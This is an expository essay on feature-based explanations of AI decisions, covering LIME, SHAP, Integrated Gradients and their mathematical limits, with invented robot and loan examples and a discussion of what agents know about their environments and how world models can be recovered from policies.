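# Feature-based explanations of AI decisions, and what they leave out about a system's knowledge of its environment

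## How feature scores are computed, and what it means for a system to know its environment

A feature-based explanation names the parts of an input that influenced an AI system's output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might list the applicant's income, debts and years in the current job, each with a number for how much it raised or lowered the result. For a photograph, the explanation is usually a heatmap marking the pixels that mattered most. These methods belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Developers use them to find faults, and auditors use them to look for discrimination.

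Most feature-scoring methods were first developed for models that make one decision about one input. But many AI systems act over time, in buildings, on roads or in games, and observers often want to know how the system interprets its situation and what it predicts will happen next. How much feature scores help with that depends on how they are computed and on what it means for a machine to know something.

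### Models, inputs and features

A machine learning model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The input consists of d features, x₁, …, x_d, which might be the fields of a form, the words of a message or the pixels of an image. The output is a number, such as a predicted price or the probability that a picture shows a dog.

A feature attribution method gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define that contribution relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. They use a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For images they suggest an all-black picture as the baseline, and for text a string of zeros in place of the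 numerical codes for the words.

Removing a feature is difficult because most models need a value for every feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods, many with separate origins, all simulate the removal of features and measure what changes. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Covert and colleagues trace the shared idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a nineteenth-century rule for finding a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one.

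### Perturbation

The most direct method changes one feature and records how far the output moves:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced by a reference value)

The symbol φᵢ (phi) is the score of feature i. A large positive score means that the output drops when the feature goes.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes an early and much-copied version for images. To test whether a network that labelled photographs was locating the object or relying on the scenery around it, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden but the ball was visible. In a picture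 of a car, one of the network's internal features responded most strongly to the lettering on the bodywork, but the label depended most on the wheel. The part of an image that most strongly activates an internal feature can therefore differ from the part that most affects the network's output.

Removing features one at a time gives misleading scores when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a model returns the larger of two numbers, and both are 1. Setting either number to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both features score 0, even though the output would fall to 0 if both were removed. If the model instead multiplies the two numbers, the scores are too high. Setting either number to 0 reduces the output to 0, so each feature scores 1, and the scores add up to 2 for an output of 1. The methods in the next two subsections therefore remove many combinations of features.

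### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single input, without changing the complicated model.

The procedure starts by choosing units that a person can understand. For text these are words, present or absent, even if the model itself works on numerical codes that nobody can read. For images they are super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME then makes many altered copies of the input by switching random sets of units off, runs the model on each copy and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Finally it fits a linear model g, in which each unit adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and those amounts are the scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

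Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which units it keeps, and the sum runs over all the copies. The weight w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, at a rate that the width σ sets. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity; Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of units with a score, since nobody can take in a thousand of them.

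"Why Should I Trust You?" gives the example of a model that diagnoses flu. LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this short list with what she knows about flu. At best, the list accurately describes how the model behaves for this patient and very similar ones. The same model may rely on other symptoms for another patient.

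Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. First, the chosen units may be unable to express what the model does. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches of the image off will not reveal the rule, because no patch is responsible for the label. Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that fits it well. They point out that one can measure how badly g fits the samples and report this error next to the scores, which at least warns the reader.

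### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theory offers a principled answer to the problem of features that work together. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide what they earn jointly, when each member's usefulness depends on who else is there. His answer was to let the members join in every possible order, note how much the total rises when a given member arrives, and average over the orders. For explanations the features are the members and the model's output is the payoff:

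φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i to S, where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two subsets with one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both other features.

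The formula divides the credit sensibly for the two small models on which one-at-a-time removal failed. Each feature gets 1/2, and the scores add up to the output. But the scores don't show how the features combined. They are the same for the model that returns the larger number, where either feature is enough, and the model that multiplies the numbers, where both are needed.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a method called SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". They define v(S) as the model's expected output given only the values of the features in S. As the features become known, the expected output moves from the average prediction over all inputs to the actual prediction, and each feature's score is the average change it contributes. For a linear model with independent features, the score is the feature's coefficient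 times the difference between its value and its average.

They also proved a uniqueness result. Consider explanations of the additive form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + …

where φ₀ is the starting value and each z′ is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not. Require that the scores add up to the output; that a missing feature score nothing; and that a feature's score never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Only the Shapley values meet all of these demands. LIME produces explanations of the same form, with weights that its inventors chose by judgement, so its scores can break the first or the last requirement. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights to put into a LIME-style regression so that it returns Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP.

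One difficulty is the amount of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty. Most programs therefore sample a fraction of the subsets, although a shortcut gives exact values for models built from decision trees.

Defining an "absent" feature is harder, because the method must still give it some value to compute v(S). It can draw values that are plausible given the features still present, or draw them independently of those features. The two approaches agree only when the features are independent of each other, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and real features seldom are. They also describe a dispute over which approach to prefer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour independent draws because the plausible ones confuse association with causation, so a feature can get credit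 merely for being associated with another that the model uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland reply that independent draws give the model combinations of values that never occur, and that its output on those may be meaningless. Both objections are sound, and the choice depends on whether one wants to describe the model's rule or its behaviour on realistic inputs.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient of a model with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes by a tiny amount. Neural networks already compute gradients during training, which makes them cheap to get. The simplest saliency map takes the size of the gradient at each pixel:

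φᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Gradients fail as feature scores where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one feature, x. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

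Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point moves from baseline to input. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations along the line are enough, while an exact Shapley calculation for an image involves an enormous number of orderings.

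Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide the whole output among the features, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first number is smaller all along the straight line from baseline to input, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full credit of 1 and the second number none. The Shapley calculation changes the numbers from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. The first change adds nothing to the output and the second adds 1, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each number 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

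The baseline affects the scores as much as the method does. Sarpong and Commey use the model that multiplies two numbers, with an input of (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first number is the same in the baseline and the input, so it scores 0 and the second scores 1. The model and prediction are the same in both cases, and each set of scores is correct for its baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that researchers who publish scores should state the baseline, how they removed features, and the other choices behind the scores.

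### Explanations without scores, and questions about design

Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, as in "had your income been higher, the bank would have approved the loan". Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, groups them with saliency maps and feature scores because all three explain a particular outcome by relating it to features of the input.

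Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, imagines a competent job applicant called Nora whom a hiring algorithm rejects. A feature-based explanation can tell Nora that her short stay in previous jobs counted against her. Nora could also ask whether the training data included people like her, why the designers reduced her career to these particular measurements, and what the algorithm was trained to optimise. Kasirzadeh argues that a full explanation should include the answers, since a different choice at any of those points could have changed the result. These questions concern how people built the system. When a system acts in a changing world, we can also ask what it has registered about that world, which feature-based explanations leave out too.

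### Agents and their environments

Take an invented example. A delivery robot carries a parcel along an office corridor, comes to a closed door, stops and waits.

The robot is an agent, meaning a system that repeatedly receives information and chooses actions. An observation is the information it receives at one moment, which here consists of readings from a door sensor, a clock, a battery gauge and a parcel label with a deadline. The environment state is how things actually are in the building, including things the robot cannot observe. For example, the observation includes whether the door is open or closed, but not whether it is locked or whether someone is about to come through from the other side. Both of those facts are part of the environment state.

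A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed. It may be a few lines of code or a large neural network, and it often assigns a probability to each action: 0.9 to waiting, 0.1 to everything else. Some agents learn their policy by trial and error from a numerical reward, a process called reinforcement learning. Our robot might earn a point for each parcel it delivers on time. Many such agents also have a value function, an estimate of the reward they will collect from a given situation. In symbols,

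V(s) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where s is the situation, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at the coming steps, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A closed door that usually opens within a minute lowers the value a little. A locked one lowers it a lot.

A world model is whatever in a system represents the environment state and how that state changes. In some agents it is a separate component that engineers can inspect, such as a map of the building with a rule for predicting where the robot will be after it turns left. A program that plans ahead can use such a component to simulate actions before taking any. Other agents are networks that learned only to choose actions. Nobody built a world model into them, and if they have one, it is spread through the network's activity. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and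 actions, from picking up the parcel to handing it over.

The feature attribution formulas above also apply to agents, with f as the probability that the policy gives to the chosen action and the readings in the observation as the features.

### A working definition of knowledge

A system knows a fact about its environment if its internal state encodes the fact and its behaviour depends on it. Researchers can use this definition to test, for example, whether a robot knows that a door is locked.

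For a system's internal state to carry a fact, the state must differ in some regular way depending on whether the fact is true, so that someone with access to the state could tell. In neural networks, researchers try to read such facts using probes, which are small models trained to detect a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. To test whether the network's behaviour depends on its internal state, they deliberately change the state and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

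Dropping either half of the definition gives odd results. Suppose the robot's memory holds the caretaker's locking timetable, but its program never reads the file. The timetable then has no effect on what the robot does. Or suppose the robot pauses for one minute at every door. It will often do the right thing when somebody is about to come through, but nothing inside it varies with whether somebody is coming.

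Knowledge also has to be true. If the robot's internal state marks the door as locked and the robot acts accordingly, but the door is only stuck, then the robot mistakenly takes the door to be locked. Investigators are often looking for such mistakes, so what a system takes to be true matters as much as what it knows. Similarly, the robot expects the door to open if its internal state contains a forecast that it will and its behaviour depends on that forecast. None of this requires the robot to be conscious or to have words for doors.

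On a rival view, knowledge is only a pattern in behaviour. The robot knows the door is locked if supposing that it knows this is the best way to predict its behaviour over a wide enough range of circumstances. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of treating a system the intentional stance, and Kasirzadeh notes that Zerilli and colleagues want opaque algorithms to be explained this way. The view's advantages are that it applies to systems whose internal workings nobody can inspect, needs no theory of how a network encodes facts, and matches the way people ascribe knowledge to one another.

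The usual objection concerns systems that behave alike but work differently. One robot might keep a map while another uses an immense table listing an action for every possible history of readings, and the two might always act the same way. They would then know the same things on the behavioural view, but perhaps not on the working definition, since the table may contain nothing that corresponds to the lock. If the robots would act alike in every possible circumstance, it is hard to say what practical difference the choice between definitions makes. But people observe a system in a limited set of situations and have to guess how it will behave in others, and how it works inside affects which guess is reasonable.

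Feature scores are designed to describe a system's behaviour rather than its internals. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* sets out a requirement called implementation invariance, under which scores may depend only on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) restates the requirement, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy it. It makes sense for someone who wants to know which inputs an output depends on, because two networks that compute the same function should not get different explanations merely because training gave them different parameters. But it also means that the scores cannot distinguish two systems that differ only internally. The scores don't give a behaviourist all the evidence she needs either, because she studies conduct across many situations and over time, and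 a set of scores concerns one output.

### The robot at the door

Suppose the policy gives waiting a probability of 0.9, and an engineer explains that number by perturbation. She changes the door sensor's reading from closed to open and the probability falls to 0.1, so the sensor gets a score of 0.8. Changing the clock, the battery gauge or the deadline moves the probability by less than 0.05, so the door sensor mattered most.

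That is useful because if the sensor had scored close to zero, the robot would have been waiting for some other reason, perhaps to save a failing battery, and she would have investigated that instead. But two quite different robots could produce the same scores. One takes the door to be locked and stays put because its routine for locked doors is to hold its position until an operator sends a new route. The other takes the door to be in ordinary use and expects someone to open it shortly. At the moment of arrival, both policies give the same probabilities for every combination of readings, so perturbation, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the two robots identical scores.

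When footsteps approach, the second robot rolls forward to follow the person through, while the first does not move. After ten minutes without footsteps, the second looks for another way round, while the first is still waiting for its operator. A building manager needs to know which robot is in the corridor to decide whether to send somebody with a key.

Each score belongs to a feature of the input, and neither the lock nor the person on the far side of the door is such a feature. A better baseline or more samples would not fix this.

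The engineer could get more out of the method by scoring earlier observations as well as the current one. If a reading from an hour ago, when the caretaker walked past with his keys, had a high score, she would have some evidence for "locked". She could also explain the value function instead of the policy, to see which readings lowered the robot's estimate of its reward. Both would give her better evidence about what the robot takes the situation to be, but she would still have to infer it from the scores and her own knowledge of buildings. Someone with different assumptions about caretakers could draw a different conclusion from the same scores.

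### Three things to explain

In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that expert systems, the rule-based programs that preceded modern machine learning, often had to justify their conclusions before anyone would adopt them. Current work, they argue, owes much of its direction to an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Many of the early advances, they write, dealt with systems that make one decision at a time, above all neural networks that classify. For these systems, researchers could assume that explaining a decision meant reporting which features were important. A classifier that labels a photograph has no further decision to make and need not anticipate the effects of its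 label.

An agent that acts in sequence chooses each action based on its earlier actions, what it observes now and where the action may lead. Baier and colleagues consider applying feature attribution to the policy network of a reinforcement learning agent. This may show which features influenced the choice of an action, but it does not explain how the action serves the agent's longer-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

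They distinguish three things an explanation of such an agent can be about. The first is the decision sequence, which consists of the actions the agent took or plans to take, the states it passed through, and the goals, instructions and history that shaped them. The second is the algorithm that produced the decisions, including how it learned and how it explores. The third is the environment as captured in the agent's world model. An explanation of the environment covers how the agent perceives and understands its surroundings, how it formed its world model, and where that model differs from reality.

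Feature scores for a single action cover a small part of the first of these. Baier and colleagues list techniques for some of the rest. Planning programs can store causal links, which are records of what each action contributes to a later one. Some methods split a value function into separate sources of reward, which shows whether an agent is moving towards a prize or away from a hazard. One of the open questions they list is how to account for events that the system's model did not capture.

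The overview is a survey and an argument, based partly on discussions at a 2024 research seminar, and it reports no new experiment. Its claim about feature attribution is mainly a point of logic, so observations are needed to find out how much is missing in practice and whether people notice. Its division of explanations is easy to apply to the robot in the corridor. An explanation of the decision sequence would place the waiting between picking up the parcel and delivering it. An explanation of the algorithm would describe how the robot learned its policy. An explanation of the environment would give what the robot's world model contains about the lock, how that information got there, and whether the door is actually locked.

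## What mathematics shows about feature scores

The two robots at the office door had identical scores because their policies gave the same output on arrival for every combination of readings. Models with different outputs can also have identical scores, even with only two features.

### Three rules with the same scores

Suppose a bank's model has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not. The second, x₂, is 1 if the applicant owns a house and 0 if not. The baseline is (0, 0), an applicant with neither, and the input to be explained is (1, 1), an applicant with both. The bank might approve only applicants who have both, approve anyone who has at least one, or use the average of the two inputs as a credit rating.

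| Rule | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 0) or (0, 1) | Output at (1, 1) | Scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| average of x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

With two features the Shapley formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ × [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

where v(S) is the output when the features in S keep their values and the others go back to the baseline. For "and" this is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½. For "or" it is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. For the average it is ½ × (½ − 0) + ½ × (1 − ½) = ½. The second feature gets the same score by symmetry.

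Integrated Gradients uses gradients, so we must write the rules as smooth formulas: x₁x₂ for "and", x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for "or", and (x₁ + x₂)/2 for the average. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, and the gradient with respect to x₁ is α for "and", 1 − α for "or" and ½ for the average. Each integrates to ½ as α runs from 0 to 1, so the scores are again 0.5 and 0.5.

The scores also agree under other rules of this kind. If the output is c when exactly one feature is present, each feature's Shapley score is ½ × c + ½ × (1 − c), which is ½ for any c. But the applicant needs to know c if she is about to lose her job. Under "and" she would lose the loan, under "or" she would keep it, and under the averaging rule her rating would halve.

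The crude method of removing one feature at a time distinguishes the three rules, although its totals were wrong for "and" and "or". Its score is 1 − c, which is 1 for "and", 0 for "or" and ½ for the average. Shapley scores add up to the output, but they don't depend on c. Any such summary loses some information, because a model with ten features has 1,024 combinations of present and absent features, each with its own output, and a feature attribution method reduces these outputs to ten numbers.

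### A feature that copies another

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a model that uses only x₁, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and the values 0 and 1 are equally likely. They use this example to ask what should happen to a feature when the method leaves it out. The average output is ½ and the output at (1, 1) is 1, so the two features' scores at that point must add up to ½.

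Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional expectations. Under this definition, the expected output is 1 if we know only that x₁ = 1. It is also 1 if we know only that x₂ = 1, because x₁ must then be 1 as well. So v(∅) = ½, while v({1}), v({2}) and v({1, 2}) are all 1. Each feature scores ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25.

The alternative draws the missing features independently of the known ones, which breaks the correlation. Fixing x₂ at 1 now leaves x₁ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v({2}) is ½ instead of 1. The first feature scores ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − ½) = 0.5 and the second scores 0.

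Shapley's method guarantees a score of zero to a team member who never changes the payoff. Janzing and colleagues explain that a feature the model never uses can still score 0.25 because this guarantee applies to the payoff v, not to the model f. Learning x₂ raises the payoff from ½ to 1, although changing x₂ would never change the model's output. Since people who read the scores usually care about f, Janzing and colleagues regard the independent draws, which SHAP's software used as a convenient approximation, as the right definition.

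Not everyone regards the 0.25 as a mistake. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate about "indirect influence", in which Adler and colleagues want a feature to get credit for the information it carries, even if changing it would not affect the model's output. Suppose a lender's form records ethnicity, but its model uses only the postcode, which is closely related to ethnicity. An auditor looking for discrimination would want a score for ethnicity, while an engineer looking for a bug in the code would not. Sarpong and Commey report a compromise from Frye and colleagues, who set features to chosen values but only in combinations that could really occur.

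Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers the algorithm receives. Their argument concerns only the numbers and needs no assumptions about causal relations outside the computer, so their scores carry no information about those relations. Conditional scores do reflect a fact about the world, that x₂ always matches x₁, but the person who calculates the scores supplies that fact from a dataset. The model f = x₁ does not represent the match. A model that used only x₂, or the average of the two, would also get 0.25 and 0.25.

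Even when the features are independent, the same model's feature scores depend on the population it serves. Janzing and colleagues discuss a model that adds two numbers, each either 1 or 2. Suppose both are 2 for a given person, but nine people in ten have a 2 for the first number and only one in ten has a 2 for the second. The scores are then 0.1 and 0.9, because the second value is further from its average, although the model treats the numbers identically. Sundararajan and Najmi had called this a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because an unusual value does more to explain an unusual output.

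### Features that contribute and features that suffice

Minimal sufficient subsets, another kind of feature-based explanation, recover some of the information that Shapley scores lose. A minimal sufficient subset is a set of features that gives the same output as the whole input, when no smaller part of the set does. Under the "or" rule, {x₁} and {x₂} are each a minimal sufficient subset at (1, 1). Under "and", the only one is {x₁, x₂}. The same is true of the averaging rule, because either feature alone gives only 0.5. This method therefore distinguishes "or" from the other two rules but cannot tell "and" from averaging.

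*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) compares Shapley scores with minimal sufficient subsets on small hand-written models that rate the sentiment of reviews. One model returns 0.9 if a film review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For a review that calls the film both good and nice, the output is 0.7. The Shapley scores are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", while the minimal sufficient subset contains only "nice".

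The disagreement widens for a review that calls the film "nice" and then "very good". The output is 0.9, and the minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}. The Shapley scores are about 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". "Nice" scores about three times as much as "very", even though the model reached its answer through the phrase "very good". This is because the Shapley calculation includes cases where "good" is missing, and "nice" then determines the output while "very" has no effect. Camburu and colleagues accept both explanations as correct, since the Shapley scores describe average importance over altered versions of the review, while the subset shows what was enough for this output on this review.

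Minimal sufficient subsets and Shapley explanations can both mislead. In one example, a model adds up a beer's scores for appearance, smell and taste. A review praises an amazing appearance (+1), a good smell (+0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6), for a total of 1. The minimal sufficient subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}, which leaves out smell and taste because their scores cancel out. The Shapley explanation includes them, but it gives "smell" 0.15, "appearance" 0.12 and "taste" 0.03, although the model counts all three aspects equally.

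Removing words can also create behaviour that the original input never produced. Camburu and colleagues tested a model that scores only smell on the review "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell". It returned −0.3, the value of "peculiar", yet "Tastes" got a Shapley score of 0.26 and "peculiar" only −0.13. The model attaches each adjective to the nearest aspect word. When the method deletes "Tastes", "horrible" attaches to "smell" and lowers the output, so "Tastes" gets a positive score.

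Camburu and colleagues recommend using the two kinds of explanation together. For the film that was good and nice, together they show that "nice" was enough and that the model could use "good" if "nice" were missing. They used simple rules because an explanation can be checked only against a model that people already understand. They expect the same problems in neural networks, which sometimes learn simple combinations of words, but the examples alone do not show how common the problems are there.

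### What a score implies about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about much larger models. It considers a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model behaves near the input. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise or lower her chances, or a hospital might ask whether its X-ray model reacts at all to a watermark in the corner.

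The theorem applies to feature attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline, which may be a single input or a set of training data. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

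There are also conditions on the model and the data. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an all-black picture usually does. The class of possible models must be moderately rich, meaning that for any behaviour in the neighbourhood, it includes models that behave that way there and continue elsewhere in a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and for linear models the scores do reveal how the model behaves.

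Suppose the user has two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and some rule for choosing between them on the basis of the scores. Let p be the probability that the rule gives the right answer in the worst case among rising models, and q the same for falling models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves p = q = ½, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

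Two models can give a feature the same score but respond differently when it changes. Suppose income is the only feature, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. Model A returns the income itself, so its output always rises with income. Model B's output rises twice as fast until it reaches 1.5 at an income of 0.75, then falls at the same rate and passes through 1 at an income of 1. Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between those outputs, so income gets a score of 1 in both models. A user who relies on that score to judge whether a slightly higher income would raise the output has to give the same answer for both models, and will be wrong about one of them.

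Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If Models A and B ignore every feature except income, linearity gives income the score it would have on its own. Conversely, income can score 0 even when a small change in it would change the output. This happens if we keep Model B as it is near the applicant but raise its output at the baseline from 0 to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any summary will give the same result for some pair of different models. They add that one can always find a pair that differs in exactly the respect the user asked about. Scores that must add up to a total depend on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the applicant and irrelevant to her question. A plain gradient does not depend on the output at a baseline, and it gives the correct answer for small enough changes.

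This is a worst-case result, and training may never produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analyzed a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n fixed and at least 2 and a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For the input x = 1 and a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope of the model between a quarter and half of the time. They also found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on networks they had trained on real data. The theorem does not rule out better results for a particular kind of model, but anyone who claims such results needs to demonstrate them.

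Their remedy is to state the task exactly and then query the model. To find out whether the X-ray model reacts to a feature, choose random values of the feature near its current one, run the model on each, and conclude that the feature matters if the output ever moves. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and we want to detect a change of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. After n queries the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

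1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough to detect an effect of a single feature more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features have to vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a watermark require roughly 20,000 queries.

### A planner and a lookup table

More queries give more of a model's outputs, but they do not show how it computes them. Scores have the same limit because of the axiom of implementation invariance, which in symbols is

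if f(x) = g(x) for every x, then φᵢ(f, x) = φᵢ(g, x)

Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give the same scores to any two models whose outputs are equal for every input. Shapley values satisfy this axiom because v(S), the value assigned to a set of features S, depends only on the model's outputs once the user has chosen how to replace missing features. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because a gradient is a limit of changes in output divided by changes in input. Janzing and colleagues remark in a footnote that the axiom is pointless if it refers to functions, since two functions with equal outputs are the same function. It is informative only when applied to algorithms, which can compute the same function in different ways.

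Suppose a warehouse robot moves between 100 squares. Its planner takes the current square and the destination as inputs, simulates possible routes on a stored map of the shelves, and returns the first move of the shortest one. An engineer runs the planner on all 10,000 pairs of inputs, records each move in a table, and installs the table in a second robot. For every pair, the two robots make the same move and get the same feature scores.

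Suppose two warehouse robots choose the same move for every input, but one plans its routes from a map and the other looks up its moves in a table. If somebody moves a shelf, an engineer can correct the map in one place, and the planner's routes will change to match. No entry in the table stands for the shelf, so she has to compute the moves again. An explanation of what each robot takes the warehouse to contain would mention this difference. No method that satisfies implementation invariance can show it, because such methods give identical feature scores to systems that produce the same output for every input.

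But the table does contain information about the warehouse. Someone who studied all 10,000 moves could see that they bend around the shelves, and could use them to redraw most of the map.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that anyone who can query its policy can extract what it has learned. They were responding to an old dispute in AI, in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to the world, with no internal representation of it.

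A world model, in the narrow sense used here, is an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the environment moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The environment must have a finite number of states, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities must not change over time. The agent has at least two actions, observes the environment state completely and never acts at random.

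A goal in this setting is an instruction such as "reach the charger, then press the button", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could have. The policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

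√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof gives the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a door 70% of the time, and the door then closes by itself. We tell the robot to do one of two things. It can turn left and push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or it can turn right and push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The turn has no effect on the door, but it shows which bet the robot's policy selects.

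With k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 35%, so a perfect agent turns right. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62%, so it turns left. We can infer from the switch at seven out of ten that the probability is about 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why δ appears in the error. Longer series of pushes give a more precise estimate.

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. These limits are less informative for rare events. If the door jams once in a hundred pushes, the limit at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of a jam, so the robot could meet the conditions without learning that the door ever jams. The conclusion also fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at every goal due immediately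 after its first action even when its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities.

The theorem requires an agent to do well on every goal, which is demanding. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when agents don't meet this requirement, using agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with goal depth at about the rate in the formula. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small artificial environment with far fewer states than an office building.

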